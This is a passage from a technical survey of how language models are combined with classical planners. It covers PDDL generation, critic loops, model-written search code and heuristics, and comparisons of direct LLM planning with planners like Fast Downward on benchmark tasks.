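- A critic receives the English descriptions and the plan, but not the PDDL files, and looks for steps that would not work.

The test set has 106 problems from four domains that were not available for developing the method. Three are well known, and the fourth, Ring and Peg, was new. A robot arm in Ring and Peg sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description doesn't include the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another, and models often left this condition out. PDDLCoder solved 40% of the Ring and Peg problems without the critic and 93.3% with it.

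The critic's success is surprising because model reviewers did poorly in the comparison of pipelines. It possibly did better because it judges a specific plan, and a robot pulling out the bottom ring is easier to notice than a missing line in a list of preconditions. This is a guess, since the tests used different models and tasks. The critic also didn't always help, as the score on Towers of Hanoi was 75% with it and 85% without it.

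The following table gives the percentage of problems solved with DeepSeek v4 Flash, with one run per problem. NL2Plan and VML_PDDL are earlier methods that generate PDDL. With chain of thought and ISR-LLM, the model finds the plan itself, and ISR-LLM then has the model check and revise it.

| | Elevator | Hanoi | Ring and Peg | Satellite | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 90 | 75 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 89.6 |
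| Chain of thought | 90 | 60 | 96.7 | 55.6 | 74.5 |
| ISR-LLM | 80 | 40 | 83.3 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| NL2Plan | 70 | 40 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| VML_PDDL | 75 | 10 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 34.9 |

Letting the model choose its tools seems to help. A version with the same tools in a fixed order solved only 56.6% of the problems, although other fixed orders might do better. The results also depend on the model. PDDLCoder solved 61.3% of the problems with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout, which rarely produced valid syntax. Even with DeepSeek, nine of the 11 failures ended with a plan that did not work, and the other two produced no plan.

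### Whether written rules are worth the cost

Both forms of direct planning beat both earlier PDDL methods in this test, though the order was different with some other models. Chain of thought matched or slightly beat PDDLCoder in two of the four domains, but it did badly on large problems and solved none with more than 100 objects.

Laule and colleagues reply that direct planning produces only a plan. A domain file is a model that a planner can reuse, with the same result each time. They also argue that without an explicit description of the problem, no one can reliably check a plan before a robot carries it out. A person can inspect the rule for picking up a block in the file and correct it for every later task, as Guan and colleagues proposed.

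The first advantage depends on how often the rules are reused. PDDLCoder used about 206,000 tokens per problem, and chain of thought used about 10,000. If all tokens cost the same, a domain file would have to serve at least 21 tasks to be cheaper than chain of thought, even if the later problem files cost nothing. A warehouse robot might reach that number in a morning, but a household robot with a one-off request would not. The test doesn't measure the benefit of reuse, because PDDLCoder wrote new rules for every problem.

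Reusing a domain file also makes its mistakes more harmful. PDDLCoder's critic checks the plan for one task, and that plan may never reach a situation where a missing precondition matters. A domain file that has produced one good plan could still allow the robot to pull a block from the bottom of a stack on the next task.

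## Language models that propose plans or write search code

In LLM+P, the model only translates, and a planner does all the planning. In two other arrangements, the model does more. It can propose complete plans for other software to check, or write code that an ordinary search program runs on every task in a domain.

### Plans and critics

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that systems like LLM+P make too little use of what a model knows. Such systems also accept only problems that PDDL can express and a planner can solve in time. In the LLM-Modulo framework, the model instead guesses a plan and separate programs, called critics, look for faults in it:

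1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Converters, which may themselves be model calls, put the plan into the format each critic needs.
3. The critics check the plan. If all the critics responsible for correctness accept it, the program returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model writes another candidate.

Hard critics check correctness, including preconditions, timing and limits on resources. The validator VAL can do these checks for PDDL problems, and a simulator can do them where no PDDL exists. Soft critics evaluate style or how well a plan fits the user's preferences, and they can be language models because the guarantee of correctness doesn't depend on them.

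Critics can also differ in how much help they give. In the five-block problem from the LLM+P paper, GPT-4's fourth move put b2 on b5, which already had a block on it. A critic could report only that the plan is wrong, or it could identify the fourth move and report that b5 is not clear. A constructive critic would suggest a change, such as putting b2 on the table.

People help write the rules once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they don't take part in the loop. A person who knows the answer may unintentionally steer the model towards it. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that a person who doesn't know the answer and can't check it is of little use as a critic.

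With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of blocks-world tasks within 15 rounds of feedback. It solved 70% of tasks in Logistics, a package delivery domain, but only about 10% in Mystery BW, a version of blocks world with misleading names. In the same group's tests without feedback, GPT-4 solved about 34% of ordinary blocks-world tasks and 4% of Mystery BW tasks. If every round were an independent attempt at those rates, 15 attempts would solve

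1 − 0.66^15 ≈ 99.8% and 1 − 0.96^15 ≈ 46%.

The actual results are much lower, which suggests that for some tasks the model almost never proposes a valid plan, no matter how many attempts the program rejects.

Kambhampati and colleagues also tried the loop on a travel-planning benchmark, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded on 0.7% of requests. Critics raised the success rate about sixfold with at most ten rounds, but more than nine in ten requests remained unsolved. The researchers built the critics from the benchmark's own scoring rules, according to *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), and a real traveller's requirements would rarely be available in that form.

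### What the critics guarantee

A plan that passes sound critics is valid under the critics' rules, though those rules may be wrong. The loop is not guaranteed to find a plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), a later test of the framework, explains that completeness depends on whether the model can generate every relevant candidate.

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) point out that the loop may never end, and that limiting the number of rounds makes it stop but doesn't make it complete. They also object that the framework assumes sound critics but doesn't explain how to get them when no formal model of the problem exists. If there is such a model, a planner may be able to use it directly.

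Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can then be orders of magnitude more efficient. They expect the loop to be more useful for problems that no planner can handle as a whole. In planning a space mission, for example, different specialists and programs each check one aspect of a plan, but none of them could produce the whole plan.

### Why the critic should not be the same model

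Kambhampati and colleagues reject the simpler option of having the model check its own plans. They base this on experiments with GPT-4 on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticize its own work made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

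A common argument for self-criticism is that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. That is true for a validator such as VAL, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the argument doesn't apply to a model that answers by recalling similar text, because the difficulty of the problem then matters little.

The evidence is old, and the broader claim that language models cannot plan no longer fits the results of the strongest models. Language models have also been useful as critics in some more recent systems, such as PDDLCoder. The point about guarantees still holds, because even a language model that usually judges plans well can accept a faulty one, and the loop can guarantee correct plans only if its critics are sound.

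### Choosing one action at a time

A model can also get feedback before it has finished a plan. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) presents PyPDDLEngine, a simulator that applies the rules of a planning problem while the model searches for a plan through tool calls. The model can load a problem, read the current state, list the allowed actions, carry out one action, start again, review its past actions and validate a complete plan.

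They tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 blocks-world tasks from the planning competitions, with 180 seconds per task. In the direct condition, the same model wrote whole plans. A validator checked each plan, and after a failure the model started again without feedback. Fast Downward ran in two LAMA configurations, which solved the same tasks.

| | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up |
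|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 | 15 | 0 |
| Haiku, whole plans | 65 | 37 | 0 |
| Haiku, one action at a time | 68 | 28 | 6 |

The step-by-step version solved three more tasks than the direct version and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task. With only one run per task, this difference in tasks solved could easily be due to chance. On the 15 tasks that Fast Downward did not solve, the step-by-step version solved four and the direct version solved two. One of the four needed a plan of 186 actions.

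Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the simulator's feedback, which shows whether an action was possible and what changed, but not whether it brought the goal closer. A planner's heuristic supplies that information, and a coding agent gets something similar from failing tests. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, but have not yet tested this.

Haiku could badly misjudge its progress. It gave up on six tasks and declared them unsolvable, although the direct version solved four of them. Every blocks-world task with a possible goal has a solution, because the arm can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required towers.

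Haiku's plans were often shorter than LAMA's, even though one LAMA configuration kept looking for shorter plans until time ran out. Göbel and colleagues suspect the model was recalling solutions from its training data. But a model that had only learned to unstack all the blocks onto the table and rebuild could also write fairly short plans, because this procedure moves each block at most twice.

### Search components written as code

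Katz and colleagues use the model before the search instead of during it. In their method, Thought of Search, GPT-4 writes two Python functions for a domain. The successor function returns every state reachable in one step from a given state, and the goal test checks whether a state is a goal. An ordinary search algorithm then uses these functions on any number of tasks, without further model calls.

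One of their examples is the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A state is the list of numbers that remain. The functions can be this short:

```
def successors(state):
    result = []
    for i, j in combinations(range(len(state)), 2):
        a, b = state[i], state[j]
        rest = [state[k] for k in range(len(state))
                if k != i and k != j]
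        values = [a + b, a - b, b - a, a * b]
        if b != 0: values.append(a / b)
        if a != 0: values.append(b / a)
        result += [rest + [v] for v in values]
    return result

def is_goal(state):
    return len(state) == 1 and abs(state[0] - 24) < 1e-9
```

Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives up to six results, so the starting state has at most 36 successors. Each of those has at most 18 successors, which in turn have at most six each. The search space has at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states, which a computer can examine in milliseconds.

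For three of the four problem sets, the search was breadth-first, which examines all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on. If the two functions are correct, this search is sound and complete and finds a shortest plan. The researchers generated the functions five times for each problem set. A person checked the code and told GPT-4 about any mistakes, and the final versions solved every task that had a solution:

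| | Tasks | Average model calls | Search time for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 1,362 | 2.2 | 2–7 seconds |
| Mini crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 6–346 seconds |
| Blocks world | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6–10 seconds |
| Logical deduction | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2–3 seconds |

These tests are easy for a search program. The blocks-world tasks had only four or five blocks, and the crossword program received ten possible answers for each clue, including the right one. Larger tasks have far too many states for breadth-first search, so they need a heuristic.

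### Tests instead of a human reviewer

Thought of Search requires a person who can read the code and recognize mistakes. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replace that person with tests. For the 24 Game, the goal test must accept [24] and reject [24, 1]. The successors of [6, 4] must include [24], [2] and [−2], and every successor must have exactly one number fewer than the state before it. The program runs a trial search with these checks and sends the model any failure, along with the state that caused it.

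The last of these checks is only partial, because a list can have the right length but contain the wrong numbers. In blocks world, the equivalent check compares the number of clear blocks with the number of blocks on the table, because every tower has one top and one bottom.

GPT-4o needed between two and six calls per domain on average, about as many as with a human reviewer. With the partial checks, its first drafts solved an average of 70% of 24 Game tasks and 40% of crosswords, and its final versions solved all of them. Its final code for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, solved 93% of the tasks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing every test doesn't prove the code correct.

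### Heuristics written by a model

If a PDDL domain file already exists, a planner can derive the successors and the goal test from it, so the model only needs to write the heuristic. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tried this in 2025. Planners normally use heuristics that work for any domain, such as FF's, but a heuristic written for a single domain can use knowledge of how its tasks work. In blocks world, for instance, it might count the blocks that still have to move and double the result, because every move takes two actions.

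The program prompts a language model several times to write a heuristic in Python. It runs each candidate in a greedy search on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that performs best. The planner then uses this heuristic for all new tasks in the domain without calling the model again.

On domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, the selected heuristics, running in the slow Python planner Pyperplan, solved more tasks than the FF heuristic, even when the FF heuristic ran in Fast Downward, whose C++ code is much faster. They were also competitive in the number of states the search examined. The FF heuristic is only one component of the planner LAMA, so these results don't show that the selected heuristics would beat a complete modern planner.

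*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the method to problems that are hard to write in PDDL. It describes both the rules and the heuristic in Rust, a general-purpose programming language. The approach often matches leading planners on tasks with numerical quantities. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) aims for heuristics that work in every domain. A model repeatedly rewrites C++ heuristics, and the program favours versions that solve more training tasks in less time.

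Optimal planning is more demanding. The standard search algorithm, A\*, guarantees a lowest-cost plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. Tests on examples can't show that a heuristic is admissible in every state, so *LeanPlan* (2026) combines model-written heuristics with proofs of admissibility. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) has models write code that selects patterns, which are small sets of a task's variables. A planner can solve the simplified task for each pattern exactly. The resulting estimate is admissible whichever variables the code selects, so a poor choice can slow the search, but the plan will still be optimal.

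### One program for a whole domain

Some domains need no search at all. Katz and colleagues took inspiration from earlier work by Tom Silver and colleagues (2023), who had a model write a Python program that produces a plan for any task in a domain. Software tries the program on a few tasks and sends the model feedback about failures. For blocks world, such a program can be very short. Here each tower is a list of blocks from bottom to top:

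```
def plan(towers, goal_towers):
    moves = []
    for tower in towers:
        for block in reversed(tower[1:]):
            moves.append((block, "table"))
    for tower in goal_towers:
        for below, block in zip(tower, tower[1:]):
            moves.append((block, below))
    return moves
```

The first loop takes every tower apart, and the second builds the towers in the goal. In the five-block problem, this takes seven moves, one more than the shortest plan. The program would solve all 102 tasks in the PyPDDLEngine comparison almost instantly, including those that Fast Downward failed to solve. But a program this simple probably doesn't exist for a domain such as Sokoban, where a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

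*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares model-written policies, which choose the next action directly, with model-written value functions, which guide a search. Running a policy is sound but not complete, since it may get stuck. The policies solved more tasks in total, but search with value functions performed more evenly across domains. Search that used both always did at least as well as search with value functions alone.

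That work also replaced every meaningful name in the PDDL files with an arbitrary symbol. The value functions often improved, so the models did not depend on familiar words to write them. In the LLM-Modulo tests, by contrast, the model wrote the plans itself, and its success rate fell from 82% in ordinary blocks world to about 10% with misleading names. Misleading names may be harder than arbitrary ones, so the two results are not directly comparable.

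### Errors that break a guarantee and errors that only cost time

Cao and colleagues define correctness for the two functions in Thought of Search. If f(s, a) is the state that action a produces from state s, a successor function is sound when

succ(s) ⊆ {⟨a, f(s, a)⟩ | a ∈ A}

and complete when

succ(s) ⊇ {⟨a, f(s, a)⟩ | a ∈ A}.

A sound function returns only real steps, and a complete one returns all of them. A sound goal test accepts only goal states, and a complete one accepts all of them.

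| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible step | The arm unstacks a block while holding another | Invalid plans |
| Missing step | The code never puts a block on the table | The search may find no plan |
| False goal | The goal test accepts [24, 1] | The search stops too early |
| Missed goal | The goal test rejects 23.99999999999999 | The search may find no plan |
| Misleading heuristic | A state near the goal gets a high estimate | Slower search, possibly a longer plan |
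| Inefficient code | The code stores states in complicated structures | Slower search |

In the first example, code written by three of the models that Cao and colleagues tested did not check that the arm was empty, so the block the arm was holding disappeared from the state. A validator can catch the resulting plans before a robot uses them.

Errors that make a search skip a valid step or fail to recognize a goal are harder to notice because they leave no plan to validate. Three of the five goal tests that GPT-4 wrote for the 24 Game check whether the result is exactly 24. Given 3, 3, 8 and 8, the only solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3), which a computer evaluates as slightly less than 24 because it rounds fractions. A search using one of these three tests would report that the puzzle has no solution.

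One mistake can break both properties. Some models wrote code that combined two numbers and then removed them from the list by value instead of by position. When this code added 1 and 4 from [1, 1, 4, 6], it removed both ones, so it produced the impossible state [6, 5] and left out the correct one, [1, 6, 5].

Incomplete code is sometimes harmless, however. One of GPT-4's successor functions only ever subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it never gets −2 from 6 and 4. A search using it can still solve every solvable puzzle, because any solution with negative numbers can be rewritten without them.

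A heuristic can't make a plan invalid, because it only affects the order in which the search examines states. But if it crashes or makes the search discard a useful state, the search can fail to find a plan. Even errors that only slow the search can matter under a time limit. For example, the crossword programs were all correct, but the slowest took more than 60 times as long as the fastest.

### The cost of 1,000 tasks

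Once a domain has more than a few tasks, having the model write search code takes fewer model calls than querying it repeatedly for each task. For Tree of Thoughts, Katz and colleagues assume five new states per step, five partial plans kept at a time and up to 16 steps. That is up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 calls per task, or 400,000 calls for 1,000 blocks-world tasks. The 15 candidates for LLM-Modulo and the 25 for heuristics are assumptions for illustration.

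| Method | Calls per task | Calls for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 1 | 1,000 |
| LLM-Modulo, up to 15 candidates | 1–15 | 1,000–15,000 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 400 | 400,000 |
| Thought of Search | None after the code is written | About 4 |
| Best of 25 heuristics | None after the code is written | 25 |

Calls also differ in length. In tests by Göbel and colleagues, Haiku used an average of about 28,500 tokens per task when it wrote whole plans, including repeated attempts, and 170,000 when it worked step by step. At those rates, 1,000 tasks would take 28.5 million tokens with whole plans and 170 million step by step. If writing a heuristic took 10,000 tokens, a batch of 25 would take 250,000, less than 1% of the total for whole plans.

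The comparison leaves out the computing time for the search and the work of writing tests or a domain file. It also applies only if every task arrives in a form the code can read. If the 1,000 requests are in English, a model has to translate each one, as in LLM+P. That adds about 1,000 calls and removes most of the saving in calls over direct planning.

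## Planning by a language model alone

Asking a language model for a plan directly takes one call per task. In 2023 these plans were usually wrong, which was the main argument for LLM+P. The strongest models now solve about as many competition-style tasks as the best classical planners, so the planners' remaining advantages are mostly guarantees and lower cost.

### The evidence from 2022 and 2023

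Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University began reporting in 2022 that language models could not plan. They released PlanBench, a set of planning tests based mostly on blocks world. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The prompts gave the rules in English with one worked example, and VAL checked the plans. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

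| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, 3–5 blocks | 6 | 34 |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 14 |
| Blocks world with misleading names | 0 | 4 |
| Blocks world with random names | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows are obfuscated tasks, which have the same structure as ordinary blocks world under different names. With random names, the stacking action from the first section might look like this:

```
(:action k3vd
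  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (p9fa ?x) (m2wz ?y))
  :effect       (and (t6hq ?x ?y)
                     (m2wz ?x)
                     (r8cn)
                     (not (p9fa ?x))
                     (not (m2wz ?y))))
```

A planner handles this version as easily as the original, but GPT-4 almost always failed. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models relied mainly on matching patterns in text. Fine-tuning helped little, as GPT-3 solved only about 20% of the blocks-world tasks after training on 1,000 examples. The faulty plans were still of some use to LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans. It needed fewer search steps when it started from a model's plan than when it started from an empty or random one.

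Models trained to reason at length before answering did better. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward on 93 competition tasks. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode each solved 63.4% of the tasks, while Fast Downward solved all but two.

### A comparison on 360 new tasks

The test by Corrêa and colleagues is much harder than PlanBench, whose blocks-world tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. They took eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, including blocks-world tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They could not use tools and had one attempt per task, and a plan counted only if VAL accepted it.

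The planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 45 per domain, that the best planner and two of the models solved.

| | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
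| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

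DecStar solved 227 tasks and LAMA solved 204, one fewer than GPT-5. With only one attempt per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could be chance, but language models clearly plan better than they did in 2023. GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245.

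Results varied widely between domains. The models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions. The planners were clearly ahead in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Miconic is simple in principle because the elevator can always fetch and deliver one passenger at a time. All three planners solved every Miconic task, so Gemini's failures there may come from difficulty keeping track of up to 470 passengers over a long plan.

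Gemini and Scorpion Maidu have complementary strengths. Choosing the better of the two in each domain, with hindsight, would have solved 279 tasks. Choosing the best of the three planners in the same way would have solved 253, so a user with several planners could also have beaten Gemini.

### Recognizing a disguised domain

When random strings replaced all the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. The other models depended more on what the names meant. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, and GPT-4.1 solved none.

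In its reasoning, Gemini consistently identified blocks world, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. For example, it recognized Sokoban from rules that describe pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Knowledge of similar tasks from its training data may therefore have helped it in the first four domains.

Gemini lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If knowledge from training explained most of its success, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognize. This is good evidence that Gemini can plan with meaningless symbols. Training may still have helped, because a model can use a familiar pattern without naming the domain.

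Other recent models still have trouble with renamed tasks. Jiang and colleagues mainly studied translation into PDDL, but also tested direct planning on 600 PlanBench blocks-world tasks with disguised names. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5%, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2% and GPT-4o solved none. GPT-5.2's score is surprisingly low, given how well GPT-5 did on larger tasks. The difference could be due to how much each model reasoned before answering.

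### Elementary questions about actions

A planner has to work out which actions are possible and what they change. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 1,040 open-ended questions about 13 domains. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and two OpenAI reasoning models.

| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | 25 | 44 | 0 |
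| Which action can never become possible? | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Which fact can never become true? | 32 | 66 | 68 |
| Which fact must every plan make true? | 29 | 56 | 49 |
| What does this action change? | 78 | 89 | 79 |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | 55 | 80 | 78 |
| Which is the first impossible action in this plan? | 62 | 26 | 70 |
| Which steps can this plan do without? | 54 | 46 | 5 |

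Kokel and colleagues conclude that even the best models are still far from planning reliably. However, some of these scores understate what the models can do, because most models could write only 1,000 tokens per answer and GPT OSS only 4,000, which is very little for a model that reasons at length. DeepSeek-R1 listed the possible actions correctly only 5% of the time here, but it solved 157 of the 360 tasks in the comparison with planners, where there was no such limit.

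The scoring was also strict. An answer that missed one possible action counted as wrong, although a model needs only one suitable action at each step to write a plan. Partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score on that question from 44% to 57%. Its score of 26% for finding the first impossible action is also misleading, because 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position.

The weakness did show up in complete plans from older models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that do not reason at length, including GPT-4o. On tasks that had a solution, 89% of the failed plans contained an impossible action. GPT-4o solved up to 77.5% of these tasks by writing whole plans, but at most 40% when it acted one step at a time and any impossible action ended the attempt. The step-by-step systems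 could inspect the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

### Two separate planning abilities

Planning may also involve abilities that improve at different rates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the ACPBench Hard questions to 11 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They then fitted statistical models of the kind that researchers use to analyse school exams. The best compromise between accuracy and simplicity had two abilities, with the probability of a correct answer given by

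p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference into a probability. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.2, the model answers correctly only 18% of the time.

Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible and what it changes, from structural enumeration, which covers what can or cannot happen anywhere in the space of states. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly affected structural enumeration.

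In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of the questions about unreachable facts correctly. With a complete, verified list of what was reachable in its prompt, it answered 70.0% correctly. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. Across the whole benchmark, the program's list was correct for 325 questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. A model that has trouble listing what is reachable could therefore benefit from software that does so, as long as the formal description of the problem is right.

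Huang and colleagues did not test the largest proprietary models and acknowledge that these may behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results don't show whether they do, because a model can often find one plan without knowing everything that is reachable.

### Domains that a model has not seen

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 40,000 tasks and plans from ten competition domains. The fine-tuned model solved 82.9% of new tasks from the same domains, but none of the 500 tasks from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase. Its plans for those 500 tasks mostly used correct syntax and permitted actions, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal.

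The small model was also sensitive to formatting. Removing the step numbers and parentheses from the plans lowered its average score from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its blocks-world score from 90% to 4%. Further training that rewarded plans accepted by VAL restored most of the blocks-world score, but the model still solved no problems in the two new domains.

This shows that a model can score high on familiar domains without being able to plan in new ones. The result is weaker evidence about large models such as DeepSeek-R1, which has about 400 times as many parameters and reasons at length before it answers. Belcamino and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence for their own setting and don't extend it to all fine-tuning. They note that ten training domains may be too few.

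Larger general-purpose models have done better in new domains. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two, one about assigning network traffic to servers and one about assigning patients to hospital beds, and found them no harder overall than three classic domains. In the PDDLCoder tests, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved nearly all the tasks in the new Ring and Peg domain by planning directly.

### Shortest plans

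The argument that language models cannot find valid plans is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023, at least for classical tasks and the strongest models. Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan. They say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, which requires a plan guaranteed to be the best possible. They also say that language models still face open challenges in numeric planning, which involves quantities such as fuel, and temporal planning, which involves durations and deadlines.

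Models do often find shortest plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on blocks-world tasks whose shortest solution follows from a formula. In one set, the model had to collect goal blocks from different towers and stack them in a given order. The bottom goal block is already on the table, so the number of actions needed is

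C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2 · (n − 1),

where n is the number of goal blocks and depth(b) is how many blocks lie on top of goal block b. Moving any block takes two actions. With three goal blocks under four others each, the program would need 24 actions to uncover them and four to build the new tower.

Gemini found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA began to fail or return longer plans at about 25. An optimal planner based on A\* solved no tasks in any of the four sets. However, both planners had only 60 seconds per task, compared with half an hour in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

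In Bohnet and colleagues' results for this set, Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks but only 21% optimally, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary. When each tower contained two goal blocks, which makes the best order harder to work out, it solved only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. These figures don't fit the paper's description of Gemini's plans as following the optimal length almost perfectly.

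Even when a model produces an optimal plan, it provides no evidence that the plan is optimal. The formula provided that evidence in these tests, but most domains have no such formula. VAL can confirm that a plan works, but not that it is optimal.

### Tasks with no solution

A validator can't check a model's claim that a task is impossible, because there is no plan to validate. A complete planner can prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state, but not if it runs out of time first. Software can check a certificate of such a proof.

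Older models rarely recognized impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten in their tests of four models, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck they had removed. The models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. In an earlier test that the paper cites, o1-preview recognized 27% of unsolvable blocks-world tasks.

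Reasoning models can also conclude that a solvable task has no solution. Goebel and Zips found that o1 sometimes did this, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in tests by Göbel and colleagues.

The available evidence on more recent models comes from tasks that are not in PDDL. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models requests that no plan could satisfy and used another language model to judge the replies. The table shows how often each model correctly refused, out of 100 cases of each type.

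| | Conflicting requirements | Missing information | Necessary tool missing | Image not accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |

These rates are higher than those of the older models on PDDL tasks, but no model was reliable on all four types. A robot that doesn't recognize an impossible request may carry out part of a plan before it gets stuck.

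### Cost and repeatability

Planning directly with a language model uses far more computing power than running a classical planner. The planners in the comparison ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, more than 100 times the planners' memory limit. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. Goebel and Zips measured average planning times of 14 to 160 seconds per task, and o1 averaged 141 seconds.

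At hypothetical prices of $10 per million tokens and 5 cents per core-hour, all 360 tasks would cost at most about $236 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $9 with a planner. These limits assume that the model uses all 65,536 reasoning tokens allowed per task, or about 24 million in total, and that the planner runs for its full half hour on each task, or 180 hours on one core. A single household task would cost well under a dollar either way, so the waiting time may matter more there, but the price difference adds up for a warehouse that makes thousands of plans a day.

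This comparison assumes that correct PDDL files already exist. If someone first has to write them, planning directly from an English description can take less computation, as it did in the PDDLCoder tests. More elaborate prompting can cancel this advantage. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and lowered the success rate of three of the four models they tested.

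A planner's results are also easier to reproduce. With the same version, files and settings, a planner that makes no random choices runs the same search every time, although a time limit can stop it at a different point. A language model usually picks its words at random, and the output of commercial services can vary even when users reduce the randomness as far as possible. Providers may also change or withdraw a model. An engineer who must explain why a robot chose a plan last month can rerun a stored planner, but may not be able to reproduce a language model's reply.

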